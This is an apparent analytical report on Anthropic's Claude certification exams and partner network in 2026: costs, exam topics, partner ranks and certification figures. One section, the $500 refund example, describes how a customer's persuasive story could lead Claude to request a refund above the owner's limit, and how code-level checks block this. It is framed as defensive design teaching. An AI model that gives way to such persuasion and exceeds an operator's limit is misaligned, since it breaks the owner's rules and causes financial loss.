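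### What Anthropic pays for computing

Haranas adds that the $3.17 billion doesn't include Anthropic's spending on cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. That is true of computing but not of the cloud companies' share of sales, which Reuters found in the sales, marketing and partnerships category. Anthropic therefore pays Amazon both for selling Claude and for running it, under separate spending categories.

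Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, more than three times the channel partner fees. These expenses include servers rented from the cloud companies, equipment leases and electricity for data centers. According to Rijo, they equaled 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter. Together with the half-year total, that implies about 72 percent in the first. If part of the drop came from a lower cost of serving customers relative to revenue, and the fees do follow gross profit, the cloud companies would have kept a larger share of each dollar in the second quarter than in the first.

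The long-term contracts are larger still. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is preliminary and can still change, and the company had filed an amended version by early November. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, under the amended version, Anthropic owes the three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion. It owes Google $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. The contracts run into the 2030s, and the payments fall due as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, whether or not Anthropic uses it. If the insurer stopped using Claude, Amazon would lose its cut of the monthly bill, but Anthropic would still owe Amazon for the capacity it had reserved.

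## What do the Claude certifications test?

The Claude certifications mainly test whether a person can choose the right design or next step for a written scenario. Candidates answer multiple-choice questions under supervision and don't build anything. Anthropic began in March 2026 with one exam (Claude Certified Architect, Foundations) and now offers five.

### The first exam

Architect (Foundations) is for solution architects, who decide how a system should fit together before programmers build it. Candidates have 120 minutes for 60 questions, some with more than one correct answer, and may not use notes, documentation or an AI assistant. The exam is available only in English and costs $125, up from $99 at launch. Firms in the network's higher ranks pay half. Only people at member firms can register, and they need a company email address.

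The passing score is 720 on a scale from 100 to 1,000, which isn't the same as answering 72 percent of the questions correctly. Candidates get different sets of questions, and the scoring adjusts for small differences in difficulty between the sets. A wrong answer lowers the score no more than a blank one, so guessing is always better than skipping a question.

The study site jc-aiwiki has published notes on the March version of Anthropic's exam guide, which Anthropic had marked "Confidential Need to Know". The guide describes six realistic projects, and each candidate gets questions about four of them, picked at random. Three of the projects are a customer support agent, a team of agents that researches a topic, and a tool that extracts data from documents. The other three involve programming with Claude. The guide also divides the exam into five subject areas.

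| Subject area | Weight | Approximate number of questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing and coordinating agents | 27% | 16 |
| Configuring and using Claude Code | 20% | 12 |
| Writing instructions and getting output in a fixed format | 20% | 12 |
| Designing and connecting tools | 18% | 11 |
| Managing context and reliability | 15% | 9 |

The *Claude Certified Architect Foundations Exam Guide* from CloudThat, a training company, gives the same weights for the current version. It adds that Anthropic recommends about six months of practical experience with Claude.

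**Agents.** An agent works in a loop. Claude requests an action, such as looking up an order. The surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and Claude chooses the next step. Candidates have to know that the program should check the status code in each response to tell whether Claude has finished, because searching the text for a phrase like "all done" is unreliable. For larger jobs, one agent can coordinate several others, but they can't see its conversation, so it has to pass on whatever they need to know. In one sample question, a report on AI in the creative industries covers only visual art and leaves out music, writing and film. The coordinating agent had divided the topic too narrowly, and the research agents had done what it asked.

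The **Claude Code** questions are largely about settings. For example, if a programmer saves the team's coding rules in a personal folder, colleagues don't receive them and get different results from Claude. Candidates also decide when Claude Code should plan before changing anything. It should plan before splitting a large program into parts, but it doesn't need a plan to fix one small bug.

**Instructions and output.** A prompt is the written instruction a developer gives Claude. The guide favors specific criteria over general advice such as "be conservative". When other software has to read Claude's answer, the developer can supply a template with fixed fields. The insurer's claims software might need a claim number, a date and an amount. A template can make sure that the amount is a number, but not that it is correct. The developer should make a field optional if the document might not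 contain the information, because Claude may invent a value for a required field.

**Tools.** A tool is an action a program lets Claude request, and Claude chooses between tools by reading their descriptions. If the tools for finding a customer and finding an order have nearly identical descriptions, Claude may look up the customer when someone asks about an order. The guide recommends rewriting the descriptions before building anything more elaborate. It also warns against giving one agent 18 tools when four or five would do.

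**Context and reliability.** Claude can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and it may miss details in the middle of a long input. A program that summarizes a long conversation to save space can reduce "Refund of $412.50 promised by March 3" to "customer wants a refund", so it should store exact amounts and dates separately. This area also covers when to hand a case to a person and how to check accuracy. A system that is right 97 percent of the time overall can still do badly on one type of document, such as handwritten medical reports in the insurer's case.

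### An example: a refund limit of $500

Suppose a furniture shop uses Claude to answer customers, and the owner says Claude must never refund more than $500. The easiest approach is to put that rule in the prompt. Then a customer asks for a $900 refund on a broken sofa and says a manager has already approved it by phone.

Claude will usually follow the rule, but nothing forces it to. Its response depends on all the text it's given, including the customer's story, and a persuasive message could lead it to request the refund anyway. If the shop gets 10,000 such requests a year and Claude follows the rule 99 percent of the time, the shop pays 100 refunds it shouldn't, which at $900 each comes to $90,000.

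The better design puts the rule in the program's code. Claude can only request a refund, and the program checks the amount against the $500 limit before passing the request to the payment system. If the request is for $900, the program blocks the payment, tells Claude that the request is over the limit and sends the case to a member of staff. The customer's story can't change the result, because the program checks only the amount. Anthropic calls this kind of check a hook.

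The second design is right because the owner said "never". A more forceful prompt might raise the success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent, but the shop would still pay ten improper refunds a year. The prompt is still useful for telling Claude how to explain the limit politely. The code should also add up all the refunds on an order, because if it checks each payment separately, Claude could refund $450 twice for the same sofa.

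One of the guide's sample questions works the same way. An agent skips its customer lookup 12 percent of the time, and the correct answer is to block refunds in code until the lookup has returned a verified customer number. In another sample question, an agent sends easy cases to staff and tries to settle difficult ones alone. The correct answer is to add clearer criteria and some examples to the prompt, because telling an easy case from a difficult one takes judgment that a simple check on a number can't supply.

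### The later exams and Pearson's role

Anthropic added three exams in July 2026, and a fifth followed in the autumn.

| Exam | Full price | Intended for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Associate (Foundations) | $99 | Consultants, project leads and others who use Claude in everyday work |
| Developer (Foundations) | $125 | Engineers who build applications with Claude |
| Architect (Foundations) | $125 | Architects who design applications and agents |
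| Architect (Professional) | $175 | Architects of systems for large companies |
| Developer (Professional) | $175 | Experienced engineers responsible for systems in daily use |

The fifth is Developer (Professional). *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion* (Millward, 2026) reports that at the end of August, Corfield expected it by the fourth quarter. Anthropic has since released it. Credly's *Claude Certified Developer* page shows a badge Anthropic issued to an engineer who passed, and a Taiwanese study guide of December 4, *2026 Claude 五張官方證照 12/07 改版實戰筆記* (AI王紫楓 purple maple, 2026), lists it among the five available exams. According to the badge, holders can diagnose failures, lead incident response and control the cost of a running system.

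In March, Anthropic promised further certifications for "sellers, architects, and developers". None of the five is specifically for salespeople, though they could take the Associate exam. It covers writing prompts, checking what Claude produces and using AI responsibly at work, according to Tutorials Dojo's *claude certification* (2026).

Architect (Professional) is broader than the Foundations exam. *CCAR-P Study Lab*, an unofficial study page, lists seven subject areas and estimates that the Foundations exam leaves out about 40 percent of the Professional material. Governance, which includes privacy law and human review of risky decisions, counts for 14 percent, and dealing with clients and managers counts for another 14 percent. For example, a candidate might have to decide what to do when a client asks for extra features halfway through a project. Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications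 for the people who put Claude to work* says every path starts with a Foundations exam, but its FAQ says people can go straight to Architect (Professional).

On June 30, Anthropic moved its exams to Pearson, an education and testing company. Candidates now take them at a Pearson test center or online under supervision. Pearson checks their identity, hears appeals and issues digital badges through its Credly service. An earlier contractor, ProctorFree, supervised the first exam.

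Subject specialists, including engineers from Anthropic's Applied AI team, designed the exams. Pearson's supervision makes it harder for candidates to have a more capable colleague take the exam for them, but it isn't evidence that the questions measure the right skills.

Anthropic is already revising three of the newer exams. From December 7, Associate (Foundations), Developer (Foundations) and Architect (Professional) will each have 70 questions, ten of them unscored, according to AI王紫楓 purple maple. Exam writers usually include unscored questions to test their difficulty before counting them. In Developer (Foundations), the weight of evaluation and debugging will rise from 2.6 percent to 10 percent. On 60 scored questions, that means six questions instead of one or two. People who passed the earlier version therefore answered very few questions about how to check whether a system works.

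### What does a pass show?

Anthropic says that a certification represents "validated capability, rather than course attendance". Certification does take more than attendance, since nobody can pass by sitting through videos. The claim of validated capability is harder to check, because neither the FAQ nor the July announcement gives a pass rate or compares certified people's work for clients with other people's. Anthropic could make that comparison, since Corfield says the company looks at the quality of partners' deployments.

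Anthropic had issued more than 175,000 certificates by early October, according to *Anthropic's Steve Corfield On Claude Frontier Academy, Adding 10,000 AI Engineers* (Millward, 2026). Without a pass rate, it is hard to tell from that number how high the standard is, because those certificates could have taken 200,000 attempts or 500,000.

At launch, candidates could take the exam only once, according to Anthropic's *Claude Certified Architect* FAQ. They can now take each exam up to four times in twelve months, with waits of 14, 30 and 90 days between attempts, and they pay full price each time. A candidate with a 30 percent chance of passing each attempt would have about a 76 percent chance of passing at least once in four. In practice, the chance probably rises with each attempt because the candidate has learned more and is more familiar with the format.

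The exam seems to demand more than memorizing definitions. Hightower, who passed in May, estimates in *The Complete Guide to Passing the CCA-F, Anthropic Claude Certified Foundations Exam* (2026) that Anthropic's practice exam left out 40 percent of what candidates needed. In *Anthropic's Claude Certified Architect Exam (CCA-F)*, he writes that the practice exam tests whether candidates recognize concepts, whereas the real one requires them to repair a broken system. *CCAR-P Study Lab* mentions a candidate who scored a perfect 1,000 on the practice exam three times and then 590 on the real one, although Anthropic had told candidates that a 900 in practice was a very good sign that they would pass. These are only a couple of accounts, and Hightower sells an exam guide, so he has a reason to stress the difficulty. Anthropic dropped the practice exam when it moved to Pearson.

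Even a hard multiple-choice exam leaves out a lot of the job. According to Credly's *Claude Certified Architect* page, people who earn the badge for the first exam "can design and build production-grade applications". The exam tests some of the design skills but doesn't require candidates to build anything. The candidate in the sofa example has to recognize that a check in the code is safer, but doesn't have to write the check, test it or explain to the shop's owner why it takes another week.

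Anthropic tests some of its own job applicants differently. For one engineering role, it gives them a longer practical task to do in their own editor and lets them use AI tools as they would at work. The CFA Institute, which certifies investment professionals, argues that realistic tasks can show that people are ready to practice as well as familiar with the concepts.

Practical tasks would be hard to use here, though, because someone would have to design them and consistently grade the work of tens of thousands of people. If candidates worked at home with AI tools, graders might also struggle to tell a candidate's decisions from Claude's. A supervised closed-book exam at least shows what the person knows without help. It would be reasonable for Anthropic to keep that format for the Foundations exams and add a practical task at the Professional level, where there are fewer candidates and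 the badges are meant to certify more.

### Shared answers and exam technique

Candidates can already buy what sellers present as real exam questions. ExamCollection's *Pass Your Anthropic CCAO-F Exam With Confidence!* offered 118 questions and answers for the Associate exam at $49.50 in August, within weeks of Anthropic announcing the exam. The site advertises a 99.6 percent pass rate and approval by "Anthropic IT Experts". It gives no proof of either claim, and the questions may be invented rather than leaked.

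Exam technique, which breaks no rules, may be a bigger problem. Uniqus' *Prerequisites & Exam Guide* lists recurring patterns reported by people who passed, including the difference between rules in a prompt and rules in code. The jc-aiwiki notes take the same lesson from the sample questions and recommend choosing the answer that enforces a rule in code when the rule must always hold. *CCAR-P Study Lab* sorts wrong answers into eight types so that readers can reject them on sight.

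These engineering habits are worth learning. But someone who has memorized "choose code over prompts" can answer the sofa question without noticing that two refunds of $450 would get past a poorly designed check. The more predictable the pattern becomes, the weaker a correct answer is as evidence that the person could design the system.

### How quickly does a certificate go out of date?

Some of what the exam covers has already changed. In *What Is the CCAR-F Exam, and Is It Worth It?*, Karo compared Anthropic's July exam guide with its product documentation and found five differences by September 1. One is just a renaming of the tool for starting another agent, from "Task" to "Agent".

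Another discrepancy could cause mistakes. In Claude Code, a "skill" is a saved set of instructions for a particular job. According to the exam guide, a setting called "allowed-tools" limits which tools a skill can use. According to the current documentation, the setting only approves those tools in advance, and removing access takes a different setting. An architect who listed only a tool for reading files might believe that Claude could no longer change them, when the setting only let Claude read them without asking.

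The exam tests both general design principles and the names of particular settings, and the names should go out of date much faster. For example, a payment limit will still belong in code next year, even if Anthropic renames its hooks.

Certificates originally lasted six months, but Anthropic extended them to twelve, including those it had already issued. The first come up for renewal in March 2027. The longer term is convenient for consulting firms, but it lets people go longer without showing that they have kept up. To renew, holders review what has changed and take a free, unsupervised assessment. Anthropic argues that its exams deserve trust because of the supervision and identity checks, but that argument won't apply to the renewal test. The test could still make people read about the changes, which may be all that Anthropic wants from it.

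### A common standard or marketing?

A common exam can help a client choose between firms. The insurer in the earlier example has never connected an AI model to its software, so it can't easily judge whether a consultant knows how. A firm of twenty people lacks Infosys's famous name, but its architects can take the same exam. Corfield, who wants the certifications to become the "gold standard", told Millward that customers need to be able to check people's skills "before their work starts".

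Anthropic is also well placed to write the exam because it knows which mistakes customers make with Claude and what will change in the next version. An outside body would have to learn both from Anthropic and would probably take longer to update its questions.

But the exam also helps Anthropic sell Claude. Consultants who have spent weeks learning Claude's settings have a reason to recommend it over a rival they know less well, and the badges they post on LinkedIn advertise it. The fees add little to Anthropic's revenue. At the top price of $175 each, the 175,000 certificates would have brought in about $31 million, or roughly eight hours of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The actual sum is lower, since most exams cost less and many firms get discounts.

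*CCAR-P Study Lab* notes that some Professional questions test when not to use Claude, so the exams aren't simply advertising. Still, they can't show whether a consultant would choose well between Claude and a rival's model. Corfield has called the certifications proof that somebody can "deploy AI safely". That is too strong for the Foundations architect exam, which covers refund limits and human review but leaves privacy law to the Professional level.

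The certifications' biggest weakness as a common standard is that the exams are restricted to partners. Customers' own engineers and most freelancers can't take them, though Corfield calls the certifications "the passport". Karo studied for several weeks before learning she wasn't eligible. Anthropic said in its launch FAQ that the first exam would open to the general public and wouldn't affect a partner's standing. The exam remains closed to the public, and certified staff now count toward a firm's rank. Opening it to everyone would make it more useful to employers but give firms one less reason to join the network.

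The certificate is most useful to the insurer as a check on the people who will do the work. A large firm with thousands of certified staff can still send four people who have never taken an exam. Anthropic's partner portal shows a firm only its total number of certifications, so the insurer should ask the proposed team for their own Credly badges. It should also ask them to describe a system they have built and what went wrong with it, which the insurer can't learn from an exam result.

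## How does a firm join the network and qualify for its benefits?

A firm joins by applying online and getting Anthropic's approval. Many of the benefits depend on its rank in the Services Track, which Anthropic added on June 3, 2026. To reach Select, the lowest rank that Anthropic counts as partnership, a firm needs ten certified people, two customers using Claude in production and one published customer story.

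### A 40-person firm applies

A firm applies through the Claude Partner Hub, the online portal that Anthropic opened alongside the Services Track. A firm that meets the published conditions can still be turned down, because the membership agreement lets Anthropic admit firms and assign their ranks at its "sole discretion". The agreement doesn't guarantee any benefits or allow members to resell Claude, and either side can end it with 30 days' notice.

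Once approved, the firm starts at the entry level, Registered. It gets access to Anthropic's training courses and exams, and commits to having at least ten certified practitioners. Anthropic doesn't quite consider it a partner yet, since "partnership begins at Select". Karl Kadon, Anthropic's global head of partner experience, said that "just anybody" couldn't necessarily call themselves a partner, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Updates Partner Program As Enterprise AI Adoption Grows*. That is stricter than Corfield's welcome in March to "any firm, at any scale".

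Ten employees now prepare for the architect exam. At the full price of $125 each, the exams cost the firm $1,250. If each person spends three days preparing, and the firm could have charged a client $1,500 for each of those days, it also gives up $45,000 in fees.

The firm also has to make sure Anthropic credits it with the results. If it bought a smaller consultancy last year and four of the ten still use their old email addresses, Anthropic won't count their certificates toward the firm's rank until it has linked the old domain to the firm's record, which takes seven to ten days. Even after passing the exam, each person counts only if they have used Claude in the past 90 days.

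Next, the firm needs customers. Anthropic's directory probably won't bring it any yet, because the *Claude Partner Network* page describes the directory as a list of firms that "have successfully delivered Claude solutions for enterprise customers". So the owner turns to two companies whose software her firm already maintains. In May a freight company starts using Claude to read customs forms, and in June an insurer starts using it to sort incoming mail. The insurer doesn't want publicity about an AI model reading its customers' letters, but the freight company agrees to a published story, and Select requires only one.

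Anthropic promotes firms on January 1 and July 1, and in 2026 it held an extra review on October 1. If everything is in place by the end of June, the firm becomes a Select partner on July 1, 2027. If the insurer's security checks delay the second system until mid-July, the firm has to wait until January 1, 2028.

The Hub shows the owner how far the firm is from the next rank. Its dashboard also tracks revenue, contract value, commissions and referrals, according to Channel Dive. Anthropic updates the firm's standing daily, although its certification FAQ describes weekly updates to the certificate count.

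A firm that brings Anthropic a new customer earns referral credit, but this doesn't raise its rank. The firm also gets "deal protection", which in the software industry usually means that the first partner to register a prospective customer won't lose the credit to another. Anthropic was already paying for introductions before the network existed. In its *Referral Partner Program Terms and Conditions* (2025), Anthropic promises a fee when a referred customer signs a contract.

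### The four levels

| Level | Active certified people | Customers with Claude in production | Public customer stories | Exam discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered | Commitment to reach 10 | None | None | None |
| Select | 10 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 | 50% |
| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, across three or more regions | 15 | 50% |

All the requirements are minimums. A Global Premier firm also needs a joint business plan with Anthropic and named executives on both sides who are responsible for it. Until August 31, 2026, these firms could take the exams free.

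Other accounts use different names for the levels. CRN's June report calls the top two Elite and Premier. Entelect (2026), a South African software firm that announced its Preferred rank in October, calls the lowest level Certified.

The exam discount would save the 40-person firm only $625 on another ten exams. Help with sales is probably worth more. Caylent, a Preferred partner, said its rank brings it into "co-sell conversations earlier", according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Gives Claude Partners New Hub, Services Tiers* (2026). Co-selling means Anthropic's salespeople and the partner's pursue a customer together, so a firm that joins the talks earlier has a better chance of getting the installation work. Caylent also said its delivery teams got resources that speed up client work.

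Anthropic has placed AI engineers of its own with some partners in the top rank, Global Premier, Corfield told Millward in August. Anthropic also promoted sandbox credits (normally an allowance for free software testing) and market development money in a June webinar for services partners, listed in its *Partner Series* (2026). Its Partner Program Guide covers the details of benefits, and the June announcement doesn't give amounts for each rank.

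### What a buyer sees in the directory

The directory shows each partner's rank, certified team, customer deployments and public references. An insurer looking for help with its claims software might find one firm with 12 certified people and three customers in production, and another with 90 people and 14 customers. Both would be Select partners, so the insurer would learn more from these numbers than from the rank.

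The numbers may also be more current than a firm's rank. *Making Sense joins Anthropic's Claude partner network* (Sugue, 2026) quotes Making Sense's revenue chief as saying that Anthropic's quarterly reviews give clients a "public, verifiable reference". Anthropic verifies each firm's standing every quarter, but it demotes firms only on December 31, after giving them 90 days' notice and a chance to recover. If a firm's certified staff left in November, it would be too late to give 90 days' notice that year, so the firm could apparently keep its rank for another 13 months unless one of the narrow exceptions in the Program Guide applied.

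This is generous to small firms and probably fair. A firm with exactly ten certified people falls below the Select minimum when one resigns, and it shouldn't lose its rank the next day. But a buyer has to check whether the certified people who qualified the firm for its rank still work there.

### Three Select partners

In October or November 2026, Making Sense, Gorilla Logic and Andela announced that they had reached Select rank. Such announcements are advertising, and members need Anthropic's written consent to issue them unless they are repeating a statement Anthropic has already approved.

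Making Sense, a technology consulting firm, gives the most detail. It has 20 certified people, twice the Select minimum. Its customer story is about Doppler, a digital marketing platform in Latin America. Making Sense built Doppler an assistant that reads a customer's account data and drafts campaigns, and a person reviews each draft before sending it. Making Sense says it launched the assistant within three months of starting the project and that each interaction costs 6.6 cents in model use.

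The story makes it fairly clear that the system exists and is in production, which is what the requirement is meant to establish. The evidence of success is weaker. The assistant is available in more than 4,800 accounts, but Doppler switches it on by default for new accounts, so that figure doesn't show how many people use it. Making Sense also says that 95 percent of users who engaged with the assistant came back across multiple months, but Sugue doesn't say how many users that was. The rate would be impressive for 3,000 people but much less so for 40. There is also no figure showing whether Doppler's customers sold more.

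*Anthropic names Gorilla Logic as Claude services partner* (Sugue, 2026) mostly describes Gorilla Logic's plans to help companies that already pay for Claude get it through security reviews and into their daily systems. The article repeats the three requirements for the rank but doesn't name a customer or report a result. Gorilla Logic must have a public customer story to qualify, and a buyer would learn more from reading that story.

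Andela offers to build applications, spread the use of Claude within companies and teach their employees about AI (Andela, 2026). Anthropic says it also counts "adoption and enablement work" toward its ranks, so a firm that specializes in teaching a client's staff can qualify without doing the kind of engineering that Making Sense did for Doppler. The insurer with the thirty-year-old claims software needs that engineering, and it can't tell from a firm's "Select" rank whether the firm can do it. In June, Anthropic said that specializations for particular industries and uses were coming, which would help.

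### What are the outcome-based incentives?

Anthropic has said very little in public about how its outcome-based incentive works. CRN's *Anthropic Targets Enterprise AI Growth With Services Partner Track, Outcome-Based Incentives* reported in June that the company was still designing it and would introduce it later in the year. The incentive would reward Claude deployments that "materially advance customer outcomes". It would presumably go to the consulting firms that deployed Claude, since CRN describes it as part of what Anthropic offers them. CRN doesn't say what result would trigger a payment, how anyone would measure it or how much Anthropic would pay.

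Anthropic's June webinar covered "the Frontier incentive", which is probably the same thing. In its announcement that month, the company also promised "rewards that grow as a partner's deployments grow". A later partner broadcast offered "program and incentive updates" before the October 1 review, so members may know more than the public does. In *Anthropic IPO Caps A Breakout Year For Its Claude Partner Network*, a November 19 review of the program's progress, Millward (2026) mentioned the Services Track but no incentive payments.

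The choice of measure matters because the results clients care about can be hard to attribute to Claude. Suppose the 40-person firm helps an insurer use Claude to process claims, and the average time to settle a claim falls from 12 days to 8. To pay the firm for that improvement, Anthropic would need the insurer's records from before and after, and some way to tell how much of it came from Claude. If the insurer also hired ten more claims staff that spring, the two effects would be hard to separate.

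Anthropic could more easily measure how much Claude the insurer uses, because it already bills for that. A payment based on usage would also fit the promise of rewards that grow with deployments. But usage is a poor measure of the customer's benefit. A badly designed system that sends every claim through Claude three times would earn the consulting firm more than one that gets the answer the first time.

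Kadon told CRN that he didn't want to reward "inputs", "logos" (the names of customers a firm can display) or "bean counting". But the ranks depend on the number of certified people, which is an input, and the number of customers in production, which is fairly close to a count of logos. The incentive will differ from the ranks if it ends up paying for measured results.

### What the ranks reward

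Still, the ranks are better than a scheme based on training alone. A firm can send 500 people through a course without deploying Claude for anyone, but it can't reach Select without two customers using Claude in production. Nick Patience, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Channel Dive that verifiable measures help Anthropic avoid the "hollow badge programs" of other vendors. That seems right for deployments and public stories, since a buyer can call the customer named in a story and ask how the project went.

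Certified headcount is easier to inflate because Anthropic's published definition counts any current certification. Ten project managers who passed the Associate exam, the cheapest, would meet the requirement just as ten architects would.

The requirements also don't count failed projects. A firm that started two projects and finished both looks the same on this measure as a firm that started 20 and finished two. The published minimums don't account for project size either, so a mail-sorting tool for 15 people counts as one customer, and so does a system that handles every claim at a national insurer. Firms choose which customers to write stories about, so unhappy customers are unlikely to appear. In August, Corfield spoke of looking at deployment quality and bringing in a "customer success score", neither of which is among the minimums that Anthropic published in June. A simple addition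 would be to show how many of a firm's deployments are still running a year later, which Anthropic could partly check from its own usage records.

The rules also favor firms that already have clients. The owner of the 40-person firm could call two companies that had trusted her with their software for years. A new firm of equally good engineers would have to persuade strangers to hire it without a rank or, probably, a place in the directory. It might do better to start as a subcontractor to a larger firm, if that firm agreed to share the credit.

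### Can a firm of any size build a Claude practice?

A ten-person firm has to meet the same requirements as a global consultancy, as Anthropic says, but they are much harder for a small firm to meet. A ten-person firm would have to certify everyone, and a 40-person firm would have to certify a quarter of its staff. Entelect has more than 2,500 engineers and could meet the Preferred requirement of 100 certified people with 4 percent of its engineers. Cognizant could reach the Global Premier figure with about 0.3 percent of its workforce.

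The 40-person firm can't become a Preferred partner unless it more than doubles in size. Even if it certified all 40 employees, put Claude into production for 30 customers (twice the Preferred minimum) and published ten stories (more than three times the minimum), it would still be a Select partner. Anthropic acknowledges this to some extent, saying that a smaller firm climbs "by growing its certified bench". Corfield was blunter in August, when he described Select as the rank for "smaller regional" firms and Preferred as the rank for medium-sized ones.

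The higher ranks require fewer customers in production per certified person. At the minimum, Select requires one for every five certified people, and Global Premier requires one for every ten.

Ranking firms partly by size is sensible. A bank that wants to install Claude in 30 countries needs a firm with enough people, and Anthropic can't lend its engineers to every member. Kadon told CRN that the difference between the ranks isn't necessarily proficiency, and that reach and the ability to invest alongside Anthropic also matter. But Anthropic's announcement says the ranks show "how deep a firm's Claude practice runs", which a buyer could easily take to mean skill. Any established firm with ten people to certify and two willing clients can build a practice that Anthropic recognizes, but it can't rise above Select with a small staff, however good its work is.

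## What had the program produced by late 2026?

By September 30, 2026, more than 150,000 people at over 4,000 organizations had earned a Claude certification. Partners say they have gained work from the program, and a few describe results for customers. But the published figures don't show how much the program increased Claude's use.

### The number of certified people

Some of Anthropic's updates count people and others count certificates.

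| Date of figure | Certified people | Certificates issued | Organizations with certified staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 3 | More than 10,000 | Not given | Not given |
| July 23 | More than 36,000 | Not given | More than 1,300 |
| August 31 | About 75,000 | About 85,000 | Nearly 2,000 |
| September 30 | More than 150,000 | Not given | More than 4,000 |
| October 2 | Not given | More than 175,000 | Unclear |

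In August there were about 113 certificates for every 100 certified people. At that ratio, the 175,000 certificates in October would belong to about 154,000 people, which fits the S-1's figure for two days earlier.

The sources disagree on the number of organizations in October. *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency* (Millward, 2026) reports that the certificates went to professionals "across 46,000 companies", but the S-1 gives just over 4,000 organizations. The 46,000 is probably the number of firms registered with the network, which was about 42,000 in August.

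As many people earned their first certification in September as in the previous five and a half months. Firms had reason to hurry because Anthropic reviewed their ranks on October 1. Interest was also high in India. Corfield told Millward that an event meant to certify 5,000 people in Bengaluru had a waitlist of 29,000.

A few very large firms may account for much of the growth. In July, Anthropic listed certification pledges from ten of them, including 50,000 from Accenture and 30,000 from PwC. The pledges total 200,000, more than the whole network had reached by the end of September. But they are targets, and Anthropic's totals don't show each firm's progress.

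### Registered firms and trained people

In August, about one registered firm in 21 had any certified staff. If the October figure of 46,000 counts registered firms, the share had risen to about one in 12.

Corfield pointed out that other vendors can take years to sign up as many partners. But registration is free, and Anthropic had already received more than 40,000 applications by June 3, less than twelve weeks after the launch. If all 42,000 firms had met their commitment to certify ten people by August, at least 420,000 people would have been certified instead of 75,000.

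By July 23, more than 400,000 people had completed Claude training through Anthropic's free partner platform, about 11 for every person who had passed a certification exam. The total counts from the start of 2026, so it may include people who finished before the network opened in March. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how much training a person had to complete to be counted. By early October, about 4,000 people had finished Basecamp, a more intensive program based on what Anthropic teaches its own applied AI staff.

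The June and July announcements don't give the total number of customers that partners have taken into production, although Anthropic tracks this for each firm in the Partner Hub. The ten firms with the large pledges appear to be Global Premier partners, a rank that requires 100 customers in production. If all ten met the requirement and no two counted the same customer, they had at least 1,000 between them, which is a rough minimum for the network. The total could be much higher, since thousands of other firms belong to it.

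That total would be a better measure of the program than the number of certificates. Geoffroy Pajot, who runs AI partnerships at the consulting firm Capgemini, said that what he hears from clients "isn't about certification counts or training volume". Corfield seems to share some of this skepticism. In the same article by Millward, he responded to other companies' announcements of huge training numbers by asking, "And, like, what are you actually doing?"

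### What Caylent gained

Val Henderson, chief executive of Caylent, the consulting firm in Irvine, California, told Haranas that the firm had about 100 Claude certifications when she met Anthropic earlier in the year and more than 1,300 by October. Caylent also formed a separate unit for Claude work. Henderson said Anthropic was introducing the firm to more customers, but she didn't say how many customers or how often the introductions led to contracts.

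Those certifications probably took a lot of time. If each of the 1,200 new ones took three days that Caylent could have billed at $1,500 a day, it gave up as much as $5.4 million in fees. That is about what 11 projects the size of the insurer's $500,000 job would bring in, before paying anyone to do the work. Caylent gave up less if people studied in the evenings or between projects.

Henderson described the work to other consulting firms at a conference in October. *You Have To Be Willing To Take Some Risks* (Kovar, 2026) reports that about 40 percent of Caylent's business comes from applied AI, which includes more than Claude work. Caylent earns its Claude revenue from services. It often begins with a short job called an activation, in which it teaches a client's employees what Claude can do. It can then help them turn common tasks into saved instructions and later into agents.

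Activations don't always lead to more work, and they need very experienced staff, whom a consulting firm would usually rather put on longer projects. Henderson said larger firms struggle with this, while Caylent already had a method from its years of working with Amazon's cloud business.

She was also frustrated that Anthropic had changed its partner portal several times in a short period, and that its targets for partners, though clear, could change. She advised accepting this, since firms unwilling to keep up with Anthropic would struggle to work with it. Keeping up is easier for Caylent than for a 40-person firm, which may have only one person to deal with the portal and can't easily certify another 20 people when a target changes.

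Few partners have criticized the program in public, and partners have little to gain from faulting a company that sends them customers. Henderson's complaints are mild, but they are believable because she is otherwise so enthusiastic.

Caylent's growth also doesn't show that the program created demand for Claude. In June, Henderson called Claude Code the "single-most-requested technology" among Caylent's customers (Haranas, 2026, *AWS AI Partner Caylent CEO On Surging Anthropic Claude Demand*). Caylent may have certified its people because clients were already asking for Claude. The introductions more clearly benefit Caylent than Anthropic, since Anthropic is already in touch with the customers it sends to partners.

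### Results that partners and customers report

Other partners have been vaguer about what they gained. PwC's head of alliances, Patrick Pugh, told Millward in the autumn that the firm had "tremendous go-to-market relationships" with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but he didn't give a figure for either.

Some accounts of customers' results include numbers. *AWS Star Caylent's FDE Push Drives Millions In AI ROI* (Haranas, 2026) credits Caylent's 125 forward-deployed engineers, who work inside customers' organizations, with saving customers millions of dollars. One customer, Smarsh, which helps financial firms keep their communications within the rules, worked with Caylent and Amazon to bring generative AI into its software development. But in June, Henderson had already named Smarsh among the customers Caylent had helped over the previous 18 months, so some of that work may predate the network's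 opening.

CBTS, a technology services firm, used itself as a test case by deploying Claude Enterprise across the company. It says the deployment produced a return on investment in less than three months (Sandle, 2026, *CBTS turns itself into an AI testbed*). CBTS presents the project as a model for medium-sized companies, so it has a commercial reason to publicize a good result.

A return like this also depends on how a company values saved time. Suppose Claude costs $50 a month per employee and saves each one an hour, which the company values at $60. The company counts a gain of $10 per employee, but it has $50 less in cash for each one unless they use that hour to bring in money or cut another cost.

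The Doppler assistant and Cognizant's contract-reading system are better examples because their builders describe a specific job and give some measure of how it went. But the builders chose which results to publish.

### Did the program increase the use of Claude?

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, according to Rijo. The network opened 19 days before the first quarter ended, but the timing alone doesn't show that the program contributed to the increase.

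The timing makes a large effect unlikely. Only about 10,000 people were certified by early June, when most of the second quarter was over, and many of them had probably passed too recently to finish an installation. The insurer's project described earlier took four months, so a consultant who passed the exam in April and started a project of that length the next day would have finished in August.

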